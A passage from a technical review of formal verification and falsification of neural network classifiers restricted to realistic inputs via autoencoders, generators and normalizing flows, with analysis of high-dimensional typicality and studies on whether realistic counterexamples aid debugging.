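a straight line that rises from 0 at x = −2 to 1 at x = 2 and is flat on either side. It differs from the true sigmoid by at most 0.12. It also adds two ReLUs per pixel, or 1,568 for a FashionMNIST image, to a decoder that had only 24 hidden neurons. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) takes another route and encloses such curves between simpler bounds, which the verifier tightens where they prove too loose.

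### A flow with simple density level sets

The radius c restricts codes, and it is unclear how this restricts images. Abu Zaid and colleagues object that training a VAE does not ensure that common images have codes near the centre and rare ones near the edge. Their model, VeriFlow, defines the permitted region by the probability density of the images themselves. This region, called an upper density level set, contains every image whose density exceeds a threshold t. The user can lower t until the set holds any desired share q of the probability. No other set with the same share has a smaller volume, so one can call this set the densest share q of the distribution.

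A solver cannot use this definition directly, because the density of images is a complicated function. VeriFlow is a flow designed so that the corresponding set of *codes* has a simple shape. Write F for the flow, x = F(z) for the image it produces from code z, and p_B for the density of the codes, which is called the base distribution. The density of the image is then

p(x) = p_B(z) · |det J(x)|,

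where J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of the inverse flow at x. Its determinant, known as the Jacobian determinant, measures how much the inverse flow expands or shrinks volume near x. Where F squeezes many codes into a small region of images, the determinant is large and so is the density.

**The determinant has to be constant.** If it equals κ everywhere, then p(x) > t exactly when p_B(z) > t/κ. The denser of two codes then always produces the denser image, and F maps each level set of the codes onto a level set of the images. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) uses the function y = e⁻ˣ to show how this fails when the determinant varies. If x is standard Gaussian, its density is 0.40 at x = 0 and 0.24 at x = 1. The corresponding points y = 1 and y = 0.37 have densities of 0.40 and 0.66, so the order reverses.

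**The level sets of the base distribution need flat sides.** A Gaussian's level sets are round balls, whose description involves squares. The Laplacian distribution has the density

p_B(z) = 2⁻ᵈ · exp(−(|z₁| + … + |z_d|)),

which depends only on the sum of the absolute values, called the *L1 norm*. Its level sets are *L1 balls*, which contain all codes with an L1 norm below some radius r. A solver can express this with one extra variable tᵢ per number: −tᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ tᵢ for every i, and t₁ + … + t_d ≤ r. For a code of 100 numbers, that makes 201 linear inequalities. The radius follows from q, because the L1 norm of a random code has a known distribution and r(q) is the value below which a share q of the codes fall.

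**The flow has to be piecewise affine**, which means that within each region it is a linear function plus a constant. ReLU networks also have this form. The solver can then encode the flow in the same way as the classifier.

VeriFlow meets these conditions mainly through additive coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into two parts, a and b, and outputs a and b + m(a), where m can be any ReLU network. Subtracting m(a) undoes the step, so m need not be reversible. Because the layer only shifts b by an amount that depends on a, it preserves volume, so its Jacobian determinant is 1. Many other flows also multiply b by a factor computed from a. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues, 2025) explains that this makes the determinant depend on the input. The scaling also multiplies two variables, which linear arithmetic does not allow.

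Coupling alone never changes a, so VeriFlow mixes the numbers with a reversible linear map before each coupling layer and reverses the mixing afterwards. A final linear map sets the overall scale. The mixing is reversible because its matrix is a product of two triangular matrices with no zeros on their diagonals. A full matrix for 784 pixels would need 614,656 weights, so VeriFlow uses smaller matrices and applies the same one at every position in the image.

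Together, these choices give

densest share q of the images = F({z : |z₁| + … + |z_d| < r(q)}).

The solver searches this L1 ball for a code z whose image F(z) violates the property. VeriFlow is also a generator placed before the network, but its region of codes corresponds to a stated share of the modelled distribution.

A flow for the toy example needs two code numbers, z₁ and z₂, because the network has two inputs. Let a₁ = 0.1 + 0.05z₁ and a₂ = 0.01z₂, and let the coupling layer output x₁ = a₁ and x₂ = a₂ + ReLU(a₁). The points lie close to the line x₁ = x₂ when x₁ is positive, and the flow multiplies every area by 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The counterexample whose code has the smallest L1 norm is (0.25, 0.25), produced by the code (3, 0). If z₁ and z₂ are Laplacian, the probability that the code's L1 norm is below r is 1 − (1 + r)e⁻ʳ, which is 80.1 per cent for r = 3. The property therefore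 holds on the densest 80 per cent of the distribution but not on the densest 81 per cent. Neither ε in the filter nor c in DFV leads to a statement of this kind.

### What "most typical" means in a hundred dimensions

Codes of two numbers are a poor guide to the codes of image models, which may contain hundreds. The effect of dimension first appears in DFV. Existing verifiers need bounded inputs, so Toledo and colleagues start from the ball of all codes within distance c of the centre, and they write that c = 5 covers 99.99994 per cent of the distribution. Since the verifiers do not accept round constraints, DFV replaces the ball with the smallest box that contains it, in which each number of the code ranges from −c to c.

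The figure of 99.99994 per cent is the probability that a *single* Gaussian number lies within five standard deviations of its mean. For longer codes, the ball and the box hold the following shares of the samples:

| Numbers in the code | Samples in the ball of radius 5 | Samples in the box | Distance of a corner from the centre | Median distance of a sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99994% | 99.99994% | 5 | 0.7 |
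| 2 | 99.9996% | 99.9999% | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| 100 | about 1 in 10¹⁵ | 99.994% | 50 | 10.0 |
| 512 | fewer than 1 in 10²³¹ | 99.97% | 113 | 22.6 |

The squared distance of a code from the centre is a sum of d squares that each average 1, so most samples lie at a distance of about √d. The density is still highest at the centre. In 100 dimensions it is about 5 × 10²¹ times higher there than at distance 10, but so little volume lies near the centre that almost no samples fall there. *StressDream* (2026), a paper on video models, also notes that the all-zero code, which is the centre, has the highest density but practically never occurs.

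The box is nearly as good for proofs as Toledo and colleagues suggest, because a property that holds throughout the box holds for 99.994 per cent of 100-number codes. A counterexample may still be unrealistic, because nearly all of the box's volume lies towards its corners, where codes are rarely sampled. A ball of radius 12 contains 99.7 per cent of the samples but fills only about 2 parts in 10³² of the box. The verifier may return a code from anywhere in the rest of the box, where the decoder had almost no training and may produce anything.

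Toledo and colleagues' experiment with verifiers avoided most of this problem because it used a two-number code and a radius of 3. That box holds 99.5 per cent of the samples, and its corners are only 4.2 from the centre. They also applied DFV with 512-number codes to a network that steers a drone. In 512 dimensions, a box of radius 3 would contain only 25 per cent of the samples, yet it would admit codes, at its corners, three times as far from the centre as a typical sample.

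VeriFlow calculates its radius from the distribution of the norm in the correct dimension, so its share q is correct for the codes. But the densest codes are not typical. For a 100-dimensional Laplacian base distribution, the L1 norm of a random code has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The densest 1 per cent of codes are those in the L1 ball of radius 78. Another 1 per cent have a norm above 125, and the remaining 98 per cent lie between 78 and 125, outside the ball.

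In the longer version of their paper, Abu Zaid and colleagues call an image from this set a "top 1% typical image". In information theory, however, the typical set contains the points whose information content, −log p(x), is close to its average, according to *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). By that definition, most codes in the densest 1 per cent are atypical because their density is too high. The same paper gives the example of a Gaussian distribution over images, centred on a plain grey picture. The plain grey image has the highest density, but every sample is grey with speckle.

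An L1 ball also has sharp corners, where the codes are unlike any that came up in the flow's training. The ball of radius 78 has 200 corners, and at each one a single number of the code is 78 or −78 and the other 99 are zero. These codes are among the densest 1 per cent, with a density about three billion times that of a code with the average norm of 100. Yet the largest of 100 Laplacian numbers is usually around 5, and the chance that any of them reaches 78 is about 1 in 10³².

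These corners matter in practice because solvers tend to return extreme points, as the previous section explained for pixels. Abu Zaid and colleagues found that extreme codes often produced out-of-distribution images, even within the densest 1 per cent. They therefore changed the base distribution so that the L1 norm follows a log-normal distribution with parameters 1 and 0.5. The densest 1 per cent then has a radius of 0.85, which is 31 per cent of the median norm, compared with 78 per cent for the Laplacian. At a corner of the ball, the one large number is still about 6 times the largest number in a usual code, down from about 15 times.

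This base distribution slightly breaks the rule that density falls with distance from the centre. For 100 numbers, the density rises from zero to a peak at an L1 norm of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, then falls. Abu Zaid and colleagues ignore the tiny low-density region at the centre, which makes no practical difference.

Limiting each number as well as their sum would directly remove the spikes. With a Laplacian base of 100 numbers, requiring every |zᵢ| to be at most 15 would exclude only 0.003 per cent of the samples, and the constraints would still be linear. However, the region would no longer be a density level set.

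Density also depends on how a file stores the image. If every brightness value were replaced by its square root, the pictures would show the same things, but the determinant of this change varies from image to image, so their order by density could change. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) argues that even a perfect density model cannot by itself decide which inputs are anomalies, because the answer should not change when the same data is stored in another reversible form. A proof for q = 0.9 therefore covers 90 per cent of what the flow generates, and 90 per cent of real inputs if the flow fits them, but these are not necessarily the images that look most natural to a person.

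### What each method admits and which solvers it needs

| | Autoencoder filter | Generator with a box of codes | Density level set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images it admits | Those that the autoencoder rebuilds to within ε at every pixel | Those that the generator produces from codes in the box | Those whose density under the flow exceeds a threshold |
| Real images it leaves out | Those that the autoencoder rebuilds badly | Those that the generator cannot produce exactly, which is nearly all of them if the code is short | The least dense, a share 1 − q if the flow fits |
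| What the user sets | ε, a difference in brightness | c, in standard deviations of the code | q, a probability |
| What the solver must accept | Two networks with a shared input, and limits on the difference between a pixel and an output | One joined network with a separate range for each input | One joined network with a limit on a sum of absolute values |

DFV requires the least of the verification tool. The joined network is an ordinary network whose inputs each have a lower and an upper limit, so constraint solvers, abstract interpretation and falsifiers can all be used on it, provided that they support its activation functions and size. Falsifiers benefit in particular, because each step changes the code, so every image they test comes from the generator.

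VeriFlow's L1 ball is difficult for some tools based on abstract interpretation, many of which represent sets of inputs as *zonotopes*, shapes formed by adding line segments together. An L1 ball is not a zonotope in three or more dimensions, so Abu Zaid and colleagues gave one such tool only part of the ball. If the density of the base distribution depended on the largest absolute value in the code, its level sets would be boxes, which are zonotopes, but such a flow seemed harder to fit to the data in their first experiments. Abstract interpretation methods that accept more general shapes are another option, but they appeared to have efficiency problems in the experiments.

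In the published version, Abu Zaid and colleagues use VeriFlow to state a form of global robustness which requires that, for every code z in the level set and every image x′ within ε of F(z), the classifier assign x′ and F(z) to the same class. Strict global robustness must fail at the boundary between two classes, but this form can hold if the flow has learned only one digit and its level set stays away from the boundary. Checking it takes more work from the solver than checking simpler properties, because it involves the flow once and the classifier twice.

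α,β-CROWN, the tool that Ladner and colleagues list in first place in the 2026 verifier competition, did not support this kind of property when Abu Zaid and colleagues ran their experiment. Marabou accepted it but behaved erratically with several networks. They ended up checking a small box of codes that contained less than 1 per cent of the intended level set.

Part of the difficulty lay in the file format for queries. Roy, Antony and colleagues explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) that the first version of the standard format, VNN-LIB, assumed a single network with one input and one output. Users had to merge their networks into one file, so they verified a different file from the one they deployed, and the solver could not reuse deductions about one copy of a network for another copy. Version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks, mark two of them as identical and relate their inputs and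 outputs. An engineer can now declare a classifier and an autoencoder separately, require their inputs to be equal and limit the difference between each pixel and its reconstruction. All benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition came in the new format. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could read most of them and fell back on the old version for features they did not support.

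## Do the confined counterexamples look more like real data?

Three research groups ran the same kind of search with and without a distribution model, and each found that the confined counterexamples looked clearly more like real data. Toledo and colleagues measured the resemblance with a score, while Xie and colleagues and Abu Zaid and colleagues judged it from a few pictures. Some of this difference was guaranteed, because a search confined to the usual output of an image generator is unlikely to return noise.

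### Two pictures from the autoencoder filter

Xie and colleagues checked their confidence property on MNIST classifiers with and without the autoencoder filter. They changed nothing else in the property, so the filter is the most likely cause of any difference. None of the counterexamples they saw without the filter looked close to an MNIST digit. They show two counterexamples found with the filter, which they consider much more meaningful.

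The two pictures are a small part of the experiment's results. Xie and colleagues tested the filtered property on MNIST with every combination of ten values of ε, twenty confidence thresholds and five sets of networks, and all 1,000 tasks produced a counterexample. They do not give the ε or the threshold used for the two pictures, although ε determines how much speckle the filter lets through.

The filter excludes the strongest noise regardless of the classifier. Its autoencoder has only ten hidden neurons, so every picture it can output is roughly a mixture of ten fixed patterns. Speckle that ranges from black to white is practically never within ε (at most 0.14) of such a mixture at every pixel. A faint smear or a tangle of strokes that resembles no digit might be. The two pictures show that the filtered search can return more realistic images than these, but not how often it does.

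### A score based on reconstruction

Toledo and colleagues scored each counterexample by how well a second VAE could reconstruct it. For the FashionMNIST experiments, this reference model encoded each image as 100 numbers, and its encoder and decoder each had two hidden layers. They made it much larger than the generator used in the search because they expected a larger model to capture the data better.

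A VAE's encoder includes a random step, so the same image gives a slightly different reconstruction each time. Toledo and colleagues therefore averaged over 100 reconstructions. If V(x) is one reconstruction of the image x, then

score(x) = average of SSIM(x, V(x)) over 100 reconstructions.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small patches of two images. Suppose two matching patches have average brightness m and m′, variances v and v′, and covariance k. Their similarity is

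(2mm′ + c₁)(2k + c₂) / ((m² + m′² + c₁)(v + v′ + c₂)),

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. Identical patches score 1. Patches whose light and dark areas do not correspond score close to 0. The SSIM of two whole images is the average over their patches.

Noise scores badly because a model trained on clothing cannot reconstruct it. If the pixels in a patch vary randomly between 0 and 1 and the model returns plain grey, the average brightness is correct, but the covariance is 0 and the variance of the noise is 0.083. The similarity is then 0.0009 / 0.0842, or about 0.01.

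A picture can score high without showing a garment. If its pixels vary only between 0.49 and 0.51 and the model again returns plain grey, the same formula gives 0.96. The score measures how well the reference model can reproduce a picture, as the autoencoder filter does with a different measure of distance.

### Results on clothing images

Toledo and colleagues ran their four falsifiers and three verifiers on 20 global properties of a small FashionMNIST classifier. Ten properties apply only to images that the classifier assigns to a particular class, like the sneaker property described earlier. The other ten apply to every image and require the score for class a to be closer to the score for class b than to the score for class c. They ran each tool five times on each property with the generator and five times without it, for a total of 100 runs per tool in each condition.

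The median score was below 0.1 without the generator and above 0.6 with it. The difference was statistically significant for each of the seven tools. Every run used the same classifier and generator, so the test gives little evidence of how the difference would vary between networks.

Toledo and colleagues also printed the best-scoring counterexamples for each tool and property. Most of those from the confined search somewhat resembled boots, trousers, sandals or other training images, and some were clearly identifiable. They used the same rule to choose the noisy and blocky unconfined pictures described earlier. This treats both methods equally but shows each at its best, so a typical confined counterexample probably looks less like clothing than the printed ones.

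The confined counterexamples tended to score higher than the median real image from the test set. Toledo and colleagues take this as a sign that the counterexamples come from the data distribution. But a picture cannot be more real than a photograph of a real shoe, so the score must also depend on something else. Smoothness is a likely factor. Real clothing has prints, seams and textures that a VAE tends to blur. A generator with a two-number code and 24 hidden neurons leaves out most of this detail, so its pictures may be easier for a VAE to rebuild.

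### Violations that remain and properties that become provable

Confinement reduced the number of runs that found a counterexample. DeepFool succeeded in 74 of its 100 runs on the original network and in 56 with the generator. PGD's successes fell from 85 to 71. Because each run stops at its first violation, these figures do not show what share of all violating images is noise.

For some properties, tools found counterexamples only without the generator. Toledo and colleagues argue that these counterexamples are likely to be invalid because they lie outside the data distribution. That conclusion is safe only when a verifier has proved the confined property, since a falsifier can miss violations. For another property, tools found counterexamples only with the generator. Those images also violate the property over the whole input space, so the unconfined searches had missed them. The generator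 can make the search easier by reducing the number of values to search over from 784 pixels to two code numbers.

The verifier nnenum proved the confined property in 25 of its 100 runs, whereas no verifier proved any property on the original network. However, nnenum stopped with a floating-point error on many of the original properties and on none of the confined ones, so it might have produced some of the new proofs only because it did not crash.

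The published counts rule this out as the whole explanation. Each property had five runs, so 25 proofs cover at least five properties, and PGD's 71 confined counterexamples cover at least 15. A property cannot both hold and fail over the same box of codes, so if both tools gave correct answers, exactly five of the 20 properties hold for the generator's images and 15 fail. On the original network, PGD's 85 counterexamples cover at least 17 properties. At least two of the five properties proved for the generator's images therefore fail when all images are allowed.

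By the same count, 15 of the 20 properties fail on images from the generator, so the classifier violates them on more than just noise. This finding does not depend on the similarity score. The method did not guarantee it either, since the confined search could have proved all 20 properties.

The five proofs cover only the pictures that this generator makes from codes between −3 and 3. Toledo and colleagues call for further work on whether such a generator faithfully represents the real inputs.

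### Code length, depth and radius

Toledo and colleagues trained 90 VAEs on FashionMNIST to see how the generator affects the results. They varied the length of the code from 1 to 32 numbers, the number of hidden layers from one to four, and the width of each layer from 16 to 256 neurons. They then searched for counterexamples with PGD alone, because the verifiers could not process the larger models.

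For each code length, 15 VAEs, 20 properties and five runs gave a maximum of 1,500 counterexamples. PGD found between 866 and 1,306, with median scores from 0.65 to 0.75. Counterexamples from codes of one or two numbers scored slightly higher than those from longer codes, but were less varied. Toledo and colleagues suggest that longer codes produce more diverse images that sometimes stray from the data, such as a sandal that appears to be printed on a shirt. Lengthening the code beyond eight numbers had little effect on the number of counterexamples or their scores.

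A score that favours a narrow set of standard images is a poor guide for choosing a code length. An engineer looking for an unexpected fault may prefer the more varied images, even if the reference model reconstructs them less accurately.

The depth of the decoder made a larger difference. Among VAEs with eight-number codes, the median score rose from 0.58 with one hidden layer to 0.68 with two and 0.79 with four. Wider layers also raised the median, from 0.59 with 16 neurons to 0.71 with 256. Decoders with fewer layers gave more counterexamples, but Toledo and colleagues recommend reducing the number of layers to obtain better ones, which contradicts their medians.

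They tested different search radii with one of these VAEs, which had eight-number codes and two layers of 256 neurons. At a radius of 0.25, PGD found 25 counterexamples in 100 runs, with a median score of 0.80. At 1.25, it found 95, and the median fell to 0.68. The score rose again as the radius increased further, to more than 0.75 at a radius of 4.

This recovery is surprising because larger boxes include less probable codes. A point chosen uniformly from the box of radius 4 typically lies about 6.5 from the centre, and only about one random code in a million lies that far out. If PGD's counterexamples were spread through the box, most came from codes that were very rare in the decoder's training. Perhaps the decoder still produces convincing clothes from such codes, or perhaps the reference model reconstructs unnatural pictures just as well. We cannot tell which from the scores alone.

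### Results on a drone network

Toledo and colleagues repeated the comparison on DroNet, a network with more than 475,000 neurons that steers a drone from 200-by-200-pixel camera images. The network outputs a steering angle and a probability of collision. Ten properties limit the steering angle when the collision probability lies in a given range. For example, the drone should not turn sharply when a collision is unlikely.

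They searched with PGD, first over all images and then through a VAE and a GAN, each with 512-number codes. Five runs on each property gave these results:

| Search space | Properties violated, of 10 | Runs with a violation, of 50 | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 10 | 50 | never above 0.11 |
| Images from the VAE | 6 | 28 | never below 0.42 |
| Images from the GAN | 2 | 9 | never below 0.42 |

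The scores with and without a generator do not overlap. Toledo and colleagues printed pictures from the last run on each property instead of choosing the best-scoring ones, which makes the visual comparison fairer than the one for clothing. The unconfined images looked like random noise, while the confined ones contained roads, trees or horizon lines.

The reference model for DroNet was again a VAE, so pictures with the faults of other VAEs, such as blur, might score higher. A GAN is trained differently and has different faults, but its counterexamples also scored far above the noise, so shared faults cannot explain the whole difference. However, all three models were trained on the same photographs, and SSIM gives almost any smooth picture an advantage over speckle.

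The VAE also produced blurrier pictures than the GAN, whose pictures had sharper lines but fewer recognisable road features. Which pictures are more realistic depends on whether one cares more about sharpness or content.

The number of violated properties also depended on the generator. The VAE led to violations of at least four properties for which the GAN led to none, although both were trained on the same data. The GAN may not produce images that violate those properties, or PGD may have failed to find them, and an engineer cannot tell which without a proof.

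### Pictures from VeriFlow's density level sets

The longer version of Abu Zaid and colleagues' 2026 conference paper includes pictures of counterexamples, which the conference version omits. They trained a separate flow for each digit on MNIST images reduced to 10 by 10 pixels, then used Marabou to check whether a small classifier was always confident when it chose 7 or 8. The solver returned noise when it searched over all images, but it returned images that resembled a 7 and an 8 when they restricted it to the densest 1 per cent of the flow's distribution.

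They judged these pictures by eye and did not score them, so the experiment does not replicate the measurements of Toledo and colleagues. They write that autoencoders give similar visual results, but claim that the flow has the advantage of control over how typical the images must be.

In one respect, VeriFlow is a harder test of whether confined counterexamples resemble real data than a VAE with a short code. A flow is reversible, so every possible image has a code, including every image of speckle. Only the restriction to a density level set can exclude noise, and it does so only if the flow gives noise a low density.

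This restriction did not always work, since extreme codes produced out-of-distribution images. For the flows in the conference paper, Abu Zaid and colleagues conclude from their statistical tests that the level sets probably still contain some out-of-distribution images.

The longer version also describes a test on unusual images, in which the classifier must have *low* confidence when it chooses 0 or 9. The threshold was 8. With the flow, the solver found images of the digits that Abu Zaid and colleagues call atypical, and the classifier rated them with high confidence.

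It is unclear which images this search covered. Abu Zaid and colleagues describe the region as a 9 per cent tail of the distribution that leaves out the most extreme 1 per cent, meaning images outside the densest 90 per cent but within the densest 99 per cent. But their formula for the precondition selects images *above* a density threshold, with a total probability of 0.01. These are the densest 1 per cent, the same share as in the test on 7 and 8.

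Requiring low confidence makes sense for strange images, because a classifier should be cautious about them, but it makes little sense for typical ones. A clear zero with a confidence of 19.1 violates the requirement even though the classifier has handled it well. If the formula is right, almost any well-written zero could be a counterexample, so it would not be surprising that the solver found images that look like digits.

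Abu Zaid and colleagues check the same kind of requirement on their conference poster, namely that all in-distribution inputs classified as zero have low confidence. They describe the resulting counterexamples as practically relevant bugs, but high confidence is usually correct for typical zeros.

### Results that would have counted against the claim

Confined search was likely to score better than unconfined search. A decoder that turns two numbers into 784 pixels cannot vary those pixels independently, so it can hardly produce speckle. Toledo and colleagues could have found a median score below 0.1 for the confined counterexamples only if the generator itself had failed, which was unlikely if it was trained with ordinary care.

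A stricter test would compare the counterexamples with random samples from the same generator. If the counterexamples scored much lower, the search would be disproportionately finding the generator's mistakes. None of the three groups reports this comparison.

A search for errors could return many more bad pictures than random sampling would suggest. In the test by Fijalkow and Gupta described earlier, all five people rated 63 of the 100 random GAN digits near-perfect, but four digits were bad. Suppose a classifier gets 1 per cent of the 96 recognisable digits wrong and half of the four bad ones. The expected number of errors is then 0.96 on recognisable digits and 2 on bad ones, so about two thirds of the errors would come from bad pictures, although these make up only 4 per cent of the generator's output.

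Fijalkow and Gupta call the counterexamples from their own search realistic because a generative model produced them, though they acknowledge that the word is subjective. Their five judges rated random samples from the generator, not counterexamples. A direct test would show people an unlabelled mix of counterexamples and real images and ask them to identify the objects or pick out the generated pictures. It would count against the claim of realism if people could not recognise the objects, or if they could pick out counterexamples much more easily than random samples from the generator. Toledo and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on their own judgement of the pictures, and they plan studies with users.

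An engineer can also look for realistic counterexamples without a distribution model by running the classifier on the test set. FashionMNIST and MNIST each include 10,000 test images. Checking them all takes seconds, and any image that violates the property is a counterexample from real data. Xie et al. and Toledo et al. compare confined search only with unconfined search, so their results do not show how often confined search finds a realistic violation that the test set missed.

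## Do realistic counterexamples help people find and fix faults?

Xie et al. and Toledo et al. both recommend realistic counterexamples for debugging, but neither group tested whether they help. Xie et al. infer the benefit from the two pictures described earlier. They did not train their networks to satisfy the properties, or use the counterexamples to repair a network. Toledo et al. write that faults on inputs outside the data distribution are false reports, which can waste developers' effort in sorting, locating and fixing faults. They left user studies to future work.

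For the claim about false reports, they cite two papers on testing, *Cats are not fish* (Berend, Xie and colleagues, 2020) and *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021). The closest evidence comes from this kind of research and from experiments with simulated road scenes, where test generators and simulators produced the images instead of verifiers. Most of the work dates from 2018 to 2022 and used networks that are small by today's standards.

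### Two counterexamples to the same property

Suppose a classifier for handwritten digits must have a confidence above 15 whenever it classifies an image as a 7. Confidence is again the highest score minus a tenth of the sum of the other nine. A search for counterexamples over all images returns a square of speckle, while a search confined to realistic images returns a badly written 7 whose top stroke is so short that the digit resembles a 1.

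| | Speckle | Badly written 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Score for 7 | 4 | 12 |
| Score for 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Score for each of the other eight digits | 2 | 1 |
| Confidence | 4 − 1.8 = 2.2 | 12 − 1.9 = 10.1 |

Both images violate the property. For the speckle image, the engineer can check whether the classifier's scanner could ever produce it. If not, the engineer can narrow the precondition or filter the classifier's inputs. Retraining is a poor option because speckle has no correct digit. Raising the confidence above 15 would satisfy the property, but the classifier would then give a meaningless answer with higher confidence. It would be more sensible to lower the confidence, but the image would still violate the property.

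The engineer can show the badly written 7 to colleagues. If they cannot tell whether it is a 7 or a 1, the classifier's low confidence is appropriate and the property is too strict. If they all read it as a 7, the classifier probably has a fault, and the engineer can start by checking how it handles 7s with a short stroke.

The engineer could then lengthen the stroke one pixel at a time and record the scores. Suppose the score for 7 rises from 12 to 18 and the score for 1 falls from 11 to 3. The confidence is then 18 − 1.1 = 16.9, which satisfies the property, so the length of the stroke matters. The engineer may then find that the training data contains few sevens with short strokes, or that several of them are mislabelled as ones. The engineer can correct the labels, collect more examples and retrain the network.

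To check the repair, the engineer needs new images of sevens with short strokes and ordinary images of ones, since the retrained classifier might now mistake ones for sevens. Rerunning the confined search would show whether the generator can still produce a violation.

The engineer can also change the speckle pixel by pixel to see which changes affect the scores, but those changes would not correspond to any group of images in the training data.

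A realistic counterexample such as the badly written 7 is useful only if people can agree on what it shows, it represents a wider group of failures, and retraining on that group improves the classifier. Researchers have studied each of these conditions, but not with counterexamples from a verifier.

### How many generated tests show a real fault?

A *test generator* produces new inputs on which a network may fail. Dola and colleagues wanted to know how many of these inputs are *invalid*, by which they mean outside the data distribution. They ran three generators on four classifiers for MNIST and four for SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Two of the generators, DeepXplore and DLFuzz, alter the pixels of real images. The third, DeepConcolic, combines symbolic reasoning about the network with ordinary runs of it.

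Dola and colleagues used a VAE to score each generated test image by how probable it was under its own reconstruction. For MNIST, they set the threshold at the value that best separated real digits from FashionMNIST clothing. For SVHN, they used CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles instead. The VAE rejected 42 per cent of the generated tests on average, and every test from DeepConcolic.

Toledo and colleagues cite this study and that of Berend and colleagues to support the claim that existing generators produce a majority of inputs outside the distribution. An average of 42 per cent is not a majority, and it depends heavily on which model is used to detect such inputs. Dola and colleagues repeated the experiment with PixelCNN++, a generative model that computes a density for each image. Both PixelCNN++ and the VAE separated digits from clothing almost perfectly, but their results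 differed widely on digits with slightly altered pixels. For one MNIST classifier, the VAE rejected less than 1 per cent of DLFuzz's images, while PixelCNN++ rejected all of them.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked people to judge validity, which they defined differently. They counted an image as valid if a person could confidently assign it to one of the classifier's classes, even if it wasn't realistic. For example, a digitally altered picture of a dog may look artificial and still obviously show a dog.

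Riccio and Tonella produced 1,080 images with five generators, using MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet. According to the generators' output, the classifier got every image wrong. Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, and two of them examined each image. Each person either chose a class or answered that the image did not belong to the task. Riccio and Tonella discarded images when the two people disagreed about validity.

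Riccio and Tonella compared these answers with the verdicts of two automatic validators, one of which was the VAE method of Dola and colleagues. The validators matched the people in 78 per cent of cases overall, but failed badly in some cases. The two people agreed on 93 of DeepXplore's MNIST images and recognised a digit in 75 of those. The VAE method rejected 65 of those 75 and accepted all 18 images in which people saw no digit. Riccio and Tonella explain that DeepXplore often lightens the black background, which never happens in MNIST. A person can still read the digit, but a VAE trained on MNIST reconstructs the image badly.

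The method also rejected 59 of DLFuzz's MNIST images, although people recognised a digit in every image on which they agreed. The two studies used different networks and settings, so we cannot compare them exactly. Still, 42 per cent probably overestimates the share of tests people would reject.

With ImageNet, the validators made the opposite mistake. Both accepted all 20 images that the generator Sinvad produced by changing the latent codes of a GAN. People agreed with one another on only ten of these images, and they saw no real object in four of those ten. According to Riccio and Tonella, the images combined familiar small details into something incoherent. The similarity score of Toledo and colleagues also relies on a VAE, so it could miss this incoherence too.

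### Recognisable images with the wrong label

A valid image can fail to show an error if it no longer shows the original digit. Every MNIST and SVHN test in the study started from a 5, and 5 remained the expected label after the generators changed the image. The table gives the share of images in which people recognised a digit, and the share of those that they still read as a 5.

| Generator | What it changes | MNIST: recognisable | MNIST: still a 5 | SVHN: recognisable | SVHN: still a 5 |
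|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels of a real image | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels of a real image | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | The code of a generative model | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | The first layers of a generative model | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | Curves that trace the digit | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

Sinvad and Feature Perturbations are the closest to confined verification because they also search through a generative model. Nearly all of their MNIST images were recognisable, but only a little over half still showed a 5. If a 5 has turned into a 3, a classifier that outputs 3 is correct. For SVHN, people agreed that 67 of Sinvad's 100 images showed a digit, but only about six of these still showed a 5, so only about six of the 100 reported errors were confirmed.

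DLFuzz did much better on MNIST because tiny changes to a real image rarely turn one digit into another. Its images are like counterexamples to a local property, which also remain recognisable because they differ only slightly from a real image. Its success therefore doesn't show that the noise-like counterexamples from a global search are useful.

A change in an image's true label matters only for some properties. The sneaker property that Toledo and colleagues tested refers only to the classifier's answer and scores, so checking it doesn't require a true label. Fijalkow and Gupta's attacks do require one, because an 8 altered enough to look like a 3 may really have become a 3.

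For one of their properties, Xie and colleagues used a second network to supply the label. They trained it to detect a single digit and required the classifier to output that digit whenever the detector recognised it. On MNIST, the verifier found a counterexample in every task except one, which ran out of time. Each counterexample shows that the two networks disagree, and an engineer must look at the picture to decide which one is wrong. This property had no autoencoder filter, so the picture might also be noise that the detector misclassified as a digit.

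### The cost of sorting tests

Dola and colleagues argue that developers who must sort through many invalid tests may stop using the tools, but they did not measure how long the sorting takes. For speckle, one glance is probably enough. Ambiguous pictures are harder to judge. In the study by Riccio and Tonella, the two people agreed about validity for 93 to 99 per cent of the MNIST images, depending on the generator, but for only 68 to 76 per cent of the house numbers. Confined search could therefore increase the time an engineer spends on each counterexample, even if more of the counterexamples are worth examining.

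Noise-like counterexamples can also waste computing time, because a verifier may run for hours and return a single unusable image. Dola and colleagues measured this kind of waste for a test generator. They added the VAE's reconstruction probability to the objective that DeepXplore maximises, so that the search favoured images the VAE classed as valid. On the smallest MNIST classifier, the original DeepXplore found about one valid test in 104 minutes, and the version with the VAE found about 29 in 97 minutes. However, they used the same VAE to guide the search and to decide which tests were valid. In the study with people, this way of checking validity had been wrong about most of DeepXplore's MNIST images, so the gain in tests that a person would accept could be much smaller.

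Invalid tests can also affect the decision to stop testing. Many generators aim for high *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons that at least one test activates strongly. In one of Dola and colleagues' examples, the valid tests covered 69 per cent of a network's neurons, and adding the invalid tests raised this to 81 per cent. A developer who used coverage as a target would have counted that increase as progress, even though it came from inputs the VAE rejected.

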